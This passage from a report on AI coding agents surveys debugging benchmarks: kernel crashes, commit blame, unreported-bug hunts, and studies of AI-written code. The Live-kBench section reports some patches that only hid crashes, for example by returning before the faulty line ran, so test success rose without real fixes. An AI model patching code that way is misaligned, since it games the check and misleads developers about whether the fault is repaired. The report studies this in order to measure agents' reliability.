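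Accurate evidence can also mislead. For a bug in the Kvrocks database, the notes correctly recorded that disk use had grown past 512 megabytes. Claude Opus 4.6 linked this to a storage setting with the same default value and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code. The real fault was a thread that got stuck while sending data to another server.

### Crashes in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has more than 20 million lines of code. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, built Live-kBench from 534 kernel crashes reported between April 2024 and December 2025. Syzbot, an automated system, found them by running the kernel on large numbers of generated inputs. Each comes with a crash report and a program that triggers the crash, so agents have much more information than in DistDebug-Bench.

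Many kernel crashes happen only some of the time, so Huang and colleagues ran each patched kernel 25 times before counting the crash as resolved. Even that is not conclusive, because a crash that occurs in one run out of ten has about a 7% chance of not appearing in 25 runs.

| Model | Crash stopped (%) | Patch also equivalent to the developers' (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2 | 19.9 |
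| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.6 | 8.2 |

The share of correct patches lies somewhere between the two columns. (Another model judged equivalence, and it required the same structure and logic, so some correct patches may not have counted.)

Some patches clearly only hid the crash, for example by returning from a function before the faulty line could run. When Gemini 3 Pro could test its patches, it stopped 75.0% of crashes instead of 58.1%, but the share of equivalent patches barely rose, from 15.0% to 15.3%. Many of the extra successes may therefore only hide the crash. When the model was told which files to change, it stopped fewer crashes (69.4%) but wrote more equivalent patches (17.2%). Testing is also slow. In an average attempt, the model worked for about five minutes and waited 33 minutes for test results.

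### Finding the change that broke a service

When a live service fails, the engineer on call often starts by asking which recent change caused it. Edge Delta's *Can AI find the commit that broke prod?* tests models on that question. In each of 36 scenarios, the model receives an alert, logs, measurements and a list of recent commits (recorded changes to the code), sometimes more than 250. It must name the commit that caused the failure or answer "none", which is correct for eight incidents with other causes, such as an expired security certificate. Some scenarios include an unrelated change made just before the failure, and in one the change that caused the failure was made about 40 hours earlier.

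By 24 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had been right in all 108 of their attempts, and 15 of the 34 models had scored at least 96%. Weaker models often blamed a commit when none was at fault. Six of the models also took part in DistDebug-Bench:

| Model | Guilty commit identified (%) | Faulty blocks found in DistDebug-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 71.8 |
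| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83 | 66.6 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash beat GPT-5.5 at identifying commits but trailed it by 19 points at finding the faulty code, so a good score on the first task doesn't guarantee a good score on the second.

Choosing the commit that caused a failure is easier than finding the faulty code, because the answer is on a list. Each commit shows only the lines that changed, and a model can rule out commits one by one until the most suspicious remains, without fully understanding the failure. In DistDebug-Bench, the candidates are all the lines in the codebase, the mistake may be years old, and the answer is often in several places. Some agents missed the faulty code behind the ZooKeeper bug even though the earlier change that made servers keep the old database was identified in the bug report. Picking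 that change from a list would have been easy. Identifying the commit is still useful, because engineers can often undo it and restore the service before anyone understands the bug.

Edge Delta sells an AI product for this kind of work and built the incidents itself. It planted faults in a demonstration shop to create some and reconstructed common types of failure for others. A score of 100% on these incidents may not carry over to a company's real outages.

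*Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, presents a more demanding benchmark called TraceRoot, in which the agent has to read the logs, edit the faulty file and pass a test that reproduces the incident. Three models with reasoning switched on each fixed all five incidents, while three without it fixed one each, mostly because they never finished. Five incidents are too few to establish much, since a model that can fix only 55% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of fixing all five.

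Models are further from solving other incident benchmarks. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), the best of eleven models reached 78% accuracy on one demonstration application and 68% on another. In about 30% of cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that strong models solve well under half of the cases in OpenRCA, which requires searching tens of gigabytes of logs and measurements. Specialized agents may not solve this, since *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that a simple harness did better than they did on OpenRCA.

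Models tend to restate the symptom when they are given only a written summary of an incident. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model attributed failed file uploads to a "backend service, API, or database" issue. The actual cause was a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers.

### What an on-call engineer has

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes eight incidents in a live messaging service that Pinto investigated with Claude Code over ten days. The agent already had everything it needed to diagnose the three incidents that did not depend on timing. Its first diagnosis was wrong in all five that did. In one of these, it went through six wrong causes before it found the real one, a limit set in a configuration file that it could have read at the start. In another, two database operations were each waiting for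 the other, and the log cut off the message that would have identified them. The full message was in the database server's own log, which the agent could not open.

The agent had less access than the company's engineers. It could not query the live database, so a person ran 28 queries for it. Pinto concludes that lack of access limited the agent more often than poor reasoning did, although reasoning errors also played a part in four of the five timing incidents. Support for this conclusion is weak because Pinto both directed the agent and classified its mistakes. In addition, about 79% of the model calls went to a cheaper DeepSeek model, and a stronger one might have made fewer errors. The conclusion does fit the results of DDBench, where extra evidence helped all ten models on the hardest bugs.

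The agent lacked knowledge as well as access. Pinto writes that the wrong diagnoses came to light only because a person knew enough about timing bugs to ask for the right evidence. On-call engineers may also remember a similar outage, and they can ask a colleague why the shutdown code keeps the database in memory or ask a user for a longer log. DistDebug-Bench leaves out these sources of information, and Jiang and colleagues removed later comments that revealed the cause. A company could give an agent some of this information in writing. Pinto's agent kept a file of explanations it had already ruled out, so that a new session would not repeat them.

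None of this shows how well engineers would do on the same tests. The people who marked the DistDebug-Bench bugs had seen the fixes, and the five researchers who reviewed the DDBench cases were checking the quality of the cases. Live-kBench compares models with developers' finished patches, and Edge Delta tested only models. The section on direct comparisons covers OpenAI's test on its own past engineering problems. The closest thing to a human comparison here is in DistDebug-Bench, where GPT-5.4's coverage was slightly lower on bugs that projects took longer to resolve (a weak correlation of −0.24). But these are calendar times, like those for Django's bugs, and do not show how many of the faulty blocks an engineer would have found.

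## Finding bugs that nobody has reported

Agents are far worse at finding bugs without an issue report or a failing test to start from than at repairing bugs that somebody has described. In benchmarks from 2026, the best agents found and fixed 59.0% of the bugs when the search covered one area of a web application, 20.0% when it covered a handful of files, and 9.5% when it covered a whole codebase. But in the same year, frontier models found many security flaws in heavily reviewed software such as the Linux kernel.

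### What a bug report supplies

Fault localisation starts from a known failure, such as the sign-up form rejecting 29 February 2000. An agent given only the form's code has to think of trying that date among thousands of others, then recognise that the form is wrong to reject it. It also has to decide when to stop, because finding no bugs may mean that the code is correct or that the agent tried the wrong dates.

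### A search through 200 web applications

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *SWEeper-Bench* by taking one bug fix from each of 200 open-source web applications and restoring the code from before the fix. They chose bugs that are hard to find but that any user would recognise as wrong, and reproduced each one by hand.

The agent received the code, a running copy of the application, a browser, and one sentence naming an area of the product, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership." Its instructions were to use the application as a real user would and to keep exploring after finding its first bug. It had up to eight hours.

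Another AI agent graded each repair by using the application in a browser. It followed one script that reproduces the bug and another that checks nearby features, and the repair had to pass both. This method accepts any repair that restores the right behaviour, however it is written. When Yao and colleagues tested the grader on the unrepaired applications and on the developers' own fixes, at least 99% of its verdicts were correct.

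They tested 15 agents. Five of them also attempted the tasks with a description of the bug, which gives the third column.

| Model | Passed (%) | Passed with the bug described (%) | Minutes per task | Cost per task ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 59.0 | | 12 | 6.41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 57.5 | | 102 | 0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.5 | | 28 | 11.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.5 | | 43 | 25.01 |
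| GPT-6 Astra | 56.5 | | 14 | 5.73 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.5 | 96.5 | 42 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.5 | | 90 | 10.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.0 | | 58 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.0 | 96.5 | 17 | 4.28 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 47.0 | | 26 | 4.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 43.5 | 96.0 | 20 | 2.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.0 | 96.0 | 17 | 0.15 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 39.5 | | 23 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.0 | 96.0 | 23 | 1.64 |
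| Qwen 3.8 Max | 28.0 | | 25 | 2.51 |

Only five tasks separate first place from fifth, so the top five agents are too close to rank. The third column is more informative. Without a description, the best of the five passed 16.5 percentage points more tasks than the worst, but with one they were practically equal. The agents also made narrower changes when they had a description. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's median patch shrank from 49 changed lines to 13.

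The bug descriptions were unusually good, however. The one for Focalboard, a program for managing projects on shared boards, said that adding a member should also put the board in that member's default sidebar category. That nearly spells out the missing code. A real user would probably have written that a board they had been sent wasn't there. The 96% therefore measures how well agents fix a bug after an excellent report, and they would probably score lower with ordinary ones.

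### Where the searches failed

To see where the agents failed, Yao and colleagues divided each attempt into five stages. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to assess the first three stages from the records of 14 of the agents, and browser tests to assess the last two.

| Stage | Attempts that got this far (%) | Share of those at the previous stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty feature | 75.4 | 75 |
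| Identified the wrong behaviour | 50.0 | 66 |
| Identified the root cause | 43.8 | 88 |
| Repaired the bug | 41.0 | 94 |
| Kept nearby features working | 40.8 | over 99 |

Nearly all of the loss comes before diagnosis begins. In a quarter of the attempts, the agent never reached the faulty feature. In AbanteCart, an online shop, Grok 4.6 fixed the handling of phone numbers and addresses on the profile page and stopped after eight minutes, without trying the photo upload that contained the bug. In another quarter, the agent reached the feature but either never performed the steps that trigger the bug or saw the failure and didn't recognise it.

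Focalboard is an example of the latter. When one user shares a board with another, the program saves the new membership but never adds the board to the recipient's sidebar. The owner sees nothing wrong, and the recipient can still open the board through a direct link. Exposing the bug takes nine steps and two accounts. The tester has to create a board, share it, log out, log in as the second user, and look for the board.

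Yao and colleagues examined four agents on this task, and all four reached the recipient's empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment. Claude Opus 5 concluded that the program was working as intended, because the project's existing tests checked that the sidebar did not change. Those tests recorded what the code already did, including the bug. The fix took only one additional function call.

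Agents also tend not to look for such failures unless told to. Without the instruction to test in the browser, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser in 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 did so in 6. Luna's pass rate fell from 42.0% to 39.5%, and GLM 5.3's from 43.5% to 31.5%.

More time brought little improvement. Yao and colleagues gave three agents 20, 40, 60 or 80 minutes on the same 40 tasks and told them to keep working until the deadline. Pass rates rose between 20 and 40 minutes and then stopped rising. The agents' highest pass rates were between 50% and 62%. Forty tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from longer searches, but extra time gives an agent no reason to recheck the empty sidebar once it has dismissed it as intended behaviour.

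### Why the scores range from 9.5% to 59%

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced Active-SWE, a benchmark of bugs from 87 projects in eight programming languages. The agent gets the codebase and a list of files to review, and must find and fix whatever is wrong in them. The list comes from the developers' fix, so it always includes the faulty files. On the 400 tasks in the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 20.0%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 18.5%.

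The repair and the grading partly explain why agents did worse when given the right files than when given only the name of a product area. When Li and colleagues ran three models with and without issue reports on a subset of the tasks, the models resolved only 57 to 59% even with the reports, compared with about 96% on SWEeper-Bench. Active-SWE grades patches with the developers' tests, which can reject a valid repair, and a quarter of its tasks contain at least two bugs that the agent must fix together. It also didn't require bugs to be obvious once seen.

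A fairer comparison asks how much of its success each agent keeps when the report disappears.

| Benchmark and model | With a description (%) | Without (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEeper-Bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.5 | 51.5 | 53 |
| SWEeper-Bench, GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.0 | 35.0 | 36 |
| Active-SWE, Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 26.0 | 44 |
| Active-SWE, GLM-5.2 | 58.0 | 17.0 | 29 |

By this measure the two benchmarks are much closer together than 59% and 20% suggest. (The Active-SWE models are also older, which could account for some of the remaining difference.)

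In SWE-Sweep, by Lieret and colleagues, an agent gets a snapshot of a codebase and has to find and fix bugs. Patel and colleagues report a best result of 9.5%. The score is probably low in large part because the agent has to search so much code. When Li and colleagues had GLM-5.2 review two mature projects whole, it fixed none of 20 recorded bugs, but it fixed three when it reviewed a couple of files at a time.

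Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect on a larger scale in *PROBE*. They took the code of 20 projects as it stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents had to report these bugs but not fix them. When asked to review a whole project in one session, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each found under 1% of the bugs. Each submitted fewer than 100 reports across all 20 projects, so they stopped long before they had covered the code. Dividing the work into 740 smaller reviews, with some background on each project, raised the share they found to about 8%. The best of ten models, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, found 20.8%.

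### What people would score

The developers of these programs had released every one of the bugs and later fixed them, so their record provides no usable human score. The same is true of the other benchmarks built from past fixes.

For a fair human baseline on SWEeper-Bench, researchers would give professional testers the same sentence and application for, say, 40 minutes and count how many of the 200 bugs they found. SWEeper-Bench involved no such testers. Testers new to the application would make the closest comparison, because a maintainer of Focalboard, for example, knows where a shared board should appear. The historical record reflects a different kind of search, in which many people used each application for their own purposes until one ran into the bug.

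PROBE allows a rough comparison of how agents and maintainers do on the bugs the other group found. Agents found at most 21% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. About 85% of the agents' reports were valid, but only about 7% of all their reports matched a maintainer's fix, so maintainers had fixed only about 8% of the agents' valid finds. Maintainers would therefore score poorly on a benchmark built from bugs that agents discovered.

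That 8% doesn't mean the maintainers couldn't find the rest, since they may have known about some and had more urgent work. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs would remain after ten years. GPT-5.6 Sol's longest list had 8,285 entries, an average of 414 per project, while the maintainers fixed an average of 123 old bugs per project in a year and a half.

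### False alarms and harmful repairs

An agent that reports everything slightly suspicious will find many bugs but waste a lot of time for the people who check its reports. SWEeper-Bench cannot detect this because it scores one known bug per task and gives no credit or penalty for most other changes. It also requires every agent to change some code, so no agent could answer that it had found nothing.

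PROBE does measure the share of reports that are valid. Paina and colleagues took 100 reports from each of nine models and had a panel of AI models try to demonstrate each bug on realistic input. The panel judged 64% to 95% of the reports valid, depending on the model that wrote them. A person who graded 180 of the same reports without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with the panel on 93% of those that neither found inconclusive. Even if 95% were valid, a list of 8,285 reports would contain about 400 false alarms.

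Tests that an agent writes for its own discoveries are weaker evidence. In Active-SWE, models had to support the bugs they claimed with tests that failed on the old code and passed on their patched version. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for every bug it claimed in 75% of tasks, and the weakest model did so in 27.5%. Such a test proves only that the patch changed the program's behaviour, because the same model decided which behaviour was correct.

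The harm is greater when the agent acts on a false alarm. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models to fix 800 short C++ programs, some of which were already correct. The programs were answers to 20 competition problems. The models had no tests to run and no record of their earlier changes. After each round, hidden tests checked whether each program was correct.

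The table gives the chance that a single round repaired a program from the buggy group and the chance that it broke one from the correct group, with randomness in the models' output switched off.

| Model and type of edit | Buggy program repaired (%) | Correct program broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one edit at a time | 2.3 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole program rewritten | 10.1 | 16.5 |
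| Qwen2.5-7B, one edit at a time | 0.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole program rewritten | 1.9 | 9.9 |

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite works through 1,000 programs, half of them buggy, making one edit to each. At these rates it would repair about 12 and break about 147. Whether such a sweep does any good depends on how many programs are buggy to begin with. If *p* is the buggy share, *r* the repair rate and *d* the damage rate, the number of correct programs rises only when

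*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *d*, or equivalently *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

That threshold is 62% for Gemini's whole-program rewrites and 93% for its single edits. Most of the code in a working application is correct, so a tool with these error rates would make the application worse.

Some programs never reached a stable version. In one, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a calculation, restored it in the next round, and gave a plausible reason each time. Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that corresponds to its judgement that code is buggy. When they suppressed this pattern, Qwen left all the correct programs alone but also repaired none of the faulty ones.

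These results are weak evidence about current agents, because both models are small and old and neither could run the code. When some randomness was allowed, whole-program rewrites repaired or broke under 2% of programs per round, and the two rates were roughly equal. On SWEeper-Bench, where agents could run the application, nearby features still worked after at least 97.5% of attempts. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) likewise reports that repairs by OpenAI's Codex agent seldom harmed what had worked before, while repairs by open models often did. In one of its checks, an agent was asked to repair 40 game-playing programs even though the game had not changed. The programs' average score rose by 15%, but four lost more than a tenth of their earlier score.

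### Security flaws in heavily reviewed software

A vulnerability that nobody knows about is also an unreported bug, and here models have had striking successes. One of OpenAI's models found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, reports. About a third of the flaws were being discussed in public, so the number that nobody else knew about may be smaller. It is still a remarkable number for a program that specialists have examined for decades. (Whether such patches remove the flaw properly is a separate problem, as the dispute over 1Password's study showed.)

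Finding bugs in less scrutinised software can require very little expertise. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites. The search took six hours.

In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) regard maintainers' time as the bottleneck in dealing with AI bug reports. They describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent these privately to six open-source projects. An unchecked list would have left the maintainers to do all of that sorting.

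In a comparison by the company Echo, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched the same three open-source projects and produced 446 findings (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). After Echo removed duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. Because the findings overlapped so little, a fourth model would probably have found more issues, and a search by a single model that finds no flaws is poor evidence that a program is safe.

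### Does a clear oracle explain the difference?

AI models may do well at finding vulnerabilities because security flaws are easy to recognize. A program should not crash or show private data to a stranger, whatever its purpose, so an agent can try something and see immediately whether it has found a flaw. This is why Syzbot, which found the kernel crashes in Live-kBench, doesn't need to understand the kernel. An agent can't recognize the empty sidebar in Focalboard as a bug in the same way, because an empty sidebar is wrong only if the program is meant to show something there.

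Some results on ordinary bugs fit this explanation. In Active-SWE, models did best on error-handling bugs and worst on those involving a program's stored state. Patel and colleagues tested whether agents foresee bugs in their own changes. Agents completed the task and avoided the bug in 18.5% of cases when it would have raised an error, and in 12.5% when it would have silently given a wrong result. But this six-point gap is small compared with the difference it is supposed to explain, between finding a thousand kernel flaws and overlooking a missing board.

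The bugs in PROBE are harder to reconcile with the explanation, because agents readily report mistakes that never cause a crash.

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes (%) | Share of agents' reports (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9 | 18.5 |
| Empty or extreme value not handled | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| No code for a kind of input the program supports | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Advertised feature not implemented | 4.7 | 2.6 |

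An agent can often recognise a wrong comparison from variable names, comments and neighbouring code, just as a reader can tell that a profit should be a difference and not a sum. The surrounding code then serves as the oracle. To notice that the code doesn't handle a kind of input, an agent has to know what the program is supposed to do for its users. Bugs that someone must see on the screen made up 3.8% of the maintainers' fixes and 0.7% of the agents' reports, although these agents mostly read code and had little chance to see any. Mistakes that can be recognised from the code, along with crashes and security breaches, therefore seem easier for agents to find than mistakes that can be recognised only by knowing the product's purpose.

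When there is no oracle, people can also judge the test results themselves. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) describes a tool that generates tests for the software around AI agents. The researchers inspected every failure by hand to decide which ones were real bugs. They found 88 previously unknown bugs, and developers confirmed 69.

An oracle doesn't help an agent that never reaches the failure, which happened in at least a quarter of the attempts on SWEeper-Bench. Reaching it depends on how widely the agent searches, and extra effort can widen the search somewhat. GPT-5.6 Luna found 5.3% of the known bugs in PROBE's 20 projects when the review cost $8, and 17.3% when it cost $131. Single runs of Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% on average, while five runs combined found 26.7%. A laboratory that runs many searches on one important program has the same advantage.

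The two kinds of result are also measured differently. OpenAI's thousand kernel issues are a count of successes, and nobody knows how many flaws remain, whereas benchmarks report the share of known bugs that a model finds. Ordinary bug finding also looks impressive as a count, since GPT-5.6 Sol produced its 8,285 reports, most of them probably valid, for $1,185. Kernel flaws might look much harder to find if someone measured the share that the model missed.

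Security judgements are not always clear either. Echo had to discard findings in which the model had mistaken documented, intended behaviour for a flaw, the opposite of Claude Opus 5's mistake with Focalboard.

Researchers could test directly whether agents lack an oracle or simply don't search well enough by telling them what a program is supposed to do, without telling them that it contains a bug. PROBE comes close to this in its full reviews, for which Claude Opus 5 wrote a summary of each project's purpose and the inputs it supports. Together with better instructions and a map of the code, the summary raised the share of known bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna found from 5.8% to 7.6%, and the share that Claude Sonnet 5 found from 5.3% to 7.9%. Those gains are small, but Opus 5 had studied the same faulty code, so its summary could easily have left out whatever the code left out. A summary written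 by the project's maintainers would make the test better.

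## Debugging code that AI wrote

Coding agents rarely foresee the kinds of defects that human authors also miss, but they can repair most of these defects once someone describes them. Agents also fix slightly fewer bugs in agent-written code than in human-written code. It is less certain whether people find AI-written code harder to debug, because the controlled experiments either used very small programs or were run before coding agents were common.

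### Foreseeing a defect while writing the change

A contributor to pytest, a Python testing tool, changed it to recognise a folder of installed packages by looking for a standard marker file. The change passed review and was merged. But conda, a popular package manager, does not create that file, so pytest began collecting tests from conda users' installed packages. The problem surfaced 23 days later.

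Foresight-SWE, Patel and colleagues' benchmark of missed bugs (November 2026), tests whether agents anticipate such problems. It uses 212 pairs of changes from 35 projects, each with an original change that had a defect and the later repair. The agent has to make the original change without the defect. In a separate test, five of the eleven models received the developers' finished change and a description of its defect, and only had to fix that defect.

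| Model | Task completed (%) | Task completed and defect avoided (%) | Defect repaired when described (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8 | 24.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0 | 20.8 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 58.5 | 18.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 18.4 | 94.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9 | 17.0 | 86.3 |
| Average of these five | 74.5 | 19.9 | 91.2 |
| Average of all eleven | 60.7 | 14.8 | |

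The gap between 19.9% and 91.2% slightly overstates the models' weakness, because the lower figure also counts tasks they failed for other reasons. But even among the tasks they completed, these five models avoided the defect only about 27% of the time. Evidently they can write the repair but don't detect that the code needs it.

All eleven models failed a task that swaps the order of two steps in a Python library. Users often give the library a generator, an object that a program can read only once. After the swap, the library reads the generator twice and gets nothing the second time. A one-line fix stores the generator's output so that the library can read it again.

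These defects were chosen because the human authors missed them, so the scores don't show that models do worse than people. The scores also don't measure how buggy AI-written code is, because an agent writes its own version of the change, which may avoid the author's mistake by luck or contain new mistakes that the hidden tests don't cover.

Patel and colleagues also tried two ways to get the agent to think ahead. In one, they told it at the start to consider edge cases that the description might not mention. In the other, they had it review its finished patch with its harness's built-in review command. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed without the defect.

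| Model | No extra instruction | Told to consider edge cases | Reviewed its own patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 / 18.4 | 82.5 / 31.6 | 69.8 / 24.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8 / 24.5 | 75.5 / 32.5 | 68.4 / 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9 / 17.0 | 44.8 / 13.7 | 57.1 / 18.4 |

Adding a sentence to the prompt improves the two stronger models' results with little effort. Self-review is less worthwhile. With it, 12 more of GPT-5.6 Sol's changes avoided the defect, but the model completed 31 fewer tasks. A task in aiohttp, a Python networking library, suggests how a more cautious agent can fail a task. When told to consider edge cases, Claude Opus 5 foresaw the defect it had previously missed, but it also tidied up nearby code and so failed the tests for the original task.

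### Whether agents' code is harder for models to repair

Code can pass every test and still be hard to fix later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this by having agents try to fix the same bug in agent-written and human-written versions of the same code. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks, deleted the contents of the relevant functions, and had an agent rewrite them from a description. The new version had to pass all the old tests and still fail the tests for the reported bug. The same model then tried to fix the bug, once in its own version and once in the developers' version.

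These are the results for the 210 bug fixes that all four models attempted:

| Model | Fixed in developers' code (%) | Fixed in agent's code (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.0 | 51.4 | −7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 49.5 | 50.0 | +0.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 56.2 | 52.4 | −3.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.4 | 56.2 | −5.2 |

The average drop was about four points, but it was larger for new features (6.3 points) and for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does (8.2 points). Each model made only one attempt per version, so luck accounts for some of the differences between models. Across all the benchmarks and types of task, though, a model succeeded on one version and failed on the other in 454 cases. If authorship made no difference, these should split about evenly, but the models succeeded on the developers' version in 292 of them and on the agent's version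 in 162.

The usual measures of bad code, such as length and complexity, did not predict which version would lead to a successful fix. The clearest clue in the code was a change in how the agent's version checked its input or handled errors. With such a change, the odds that only the developers' version led to a successful fix were 1.8 times as high. For example, suppose that in the sign-up form from the first section, the developers' function for counting days raises an error when it receives month 13, while an agent's version returns 30. No existing test covers month 13, so both versions pass. Later, somebody asks for the form to display a message when a date is impossible. A fix that relies on the error would work on the developers' version but do nothing on the agent's.

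An AI judge directly linked the failed test to a difference of this kind in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, so most of the failures remain unexplained.

The comparison may also favour the developers' code for reasons unrelated to its quality. OpenAI found that models have memorised some SWE-bench fixes, and a memorised fix fits the developers' version better. People working with that version also wrote the issue reports and tests. Finally, the experiment excluded every case in which the agent's rewrite removed the bug, where the agent arguably wrote better code. The true effect on bug fixes could well be smaller than four points.

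It is much smaller than the loss on ChainSWE, where agents' success rate fell by 22 points when they worked on top of their own earlier fixes. Those fixes could be wrong or incomplete, whereas here the agent's code had to pass all the old tests before the second step began. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that flawed fixes hinder agents more than working code that is awkward to maintain does.

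### Bugs in applications that agents built

The study above put small pieces of agent-written code into projects that people had designed. Hackett's *Web Debug Bench* instead tests models on web applications that an agent planned, wrote and tested by itself. Whenever one of the agent's tests failed, the failure became a debugging problem. The model being tested receives the code and the error message, and has to locate and explain the root cause.

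In results from about April 2026, Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 68%, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61%, and Gemini 3 scored 48%. These scores cover only the 177 hardest problems. Hackett began with 432 and removed 255 that every agent consistently solved. If we count those 255 as solved, the scores rise to about 87%, 84% and 79%.

One of the harder bugs was in a veterinary practice's prescription program. When a user entered a follow-up date, older data arriving from the server sometimes overwrote it before the program had saved it. Codex found the cause in one of three attempts. In the other two, it attributed the bug to the server code, as Claude Code and Gemini did every time. This is another timing bug, and the agents settled on a plausible explanation too early, as they did on failures in distributed systems.

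Hackett works for Replay, which sells a debugger that records a program as it runs so that a user or agent can go back through the recording. Claude Code scored 76% when it had this tool and a recording of the failure. That result needs independent confirmation, because an agent using the same tool wrote the answer key, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the judges. The benchmark includes no human-written applications, so it can't show whether applications written by agents are harder to debug than those written by people.

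### Whether it is harder for people

A programmer who asks a model for code may understand it less well than code they wrote themselves. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java function alone, wrote another with the help of a chat model, Qwen3-32B, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four bugs in each of the participant's two functions and five in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them by reading the code.

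| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with the model | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked places that had no bug | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Using the model reduced the average writing time from about 25 minutes to 15, but participants then spent half a minute longer looking for bugs. They also missed more bugs, which in a real project could take up far more time than the ten minutes saved. Those who relied most on the model's code tended to take longer to find each bug.

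The advantage of having written the code may be smaller for bugs that arise naturally. Participants said they found 59% of the bugs in their own code because they remembered what the line used to say, compared with 34% in the code they had written with the model. Remembering the original line exposes a bug that somebody planted later, but it helps much less with a mistake the programmer made when first writing the line, because the line still looks the way they remember it.

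The disadvantage of AI-written code may be greater in larger programs. Several participants expected this, and a coding agent leaves its user with less to do than a chatbot does. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 54 students who each built a website, in which those who used an agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

A model had written two of the three ready-made functions, but participants would probably also have struggled with a stranger's code, so the last column of the table doesn't show that AI authorship caused the difficulty. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to give people unfamiliar code written both with and without AI. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an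 AI assistant and some without. New developers then extended that code without any AI. They took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the earlier developer had used AI.

This experiment is the best evidence that AI assistance does not make code harder for the next person to work on, but the second group added features rather than looking for bugs. The experiment also took place in late 2024, when developers typically accepted or edited short suggestions, so it provides little evidence about applications that an agent wrote almost unaided.

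Opinion surveys are more pessimistic. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a poll by the research firm Coleman Parkes for Undo. According to the poll, coding agents have moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo sells software for finding the root causes of bugs, and the poll recorded respondents' opinions, so it is weak evidence that AI-written code contains more bugs or takes longer to fix.

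### Whether people lose the skill

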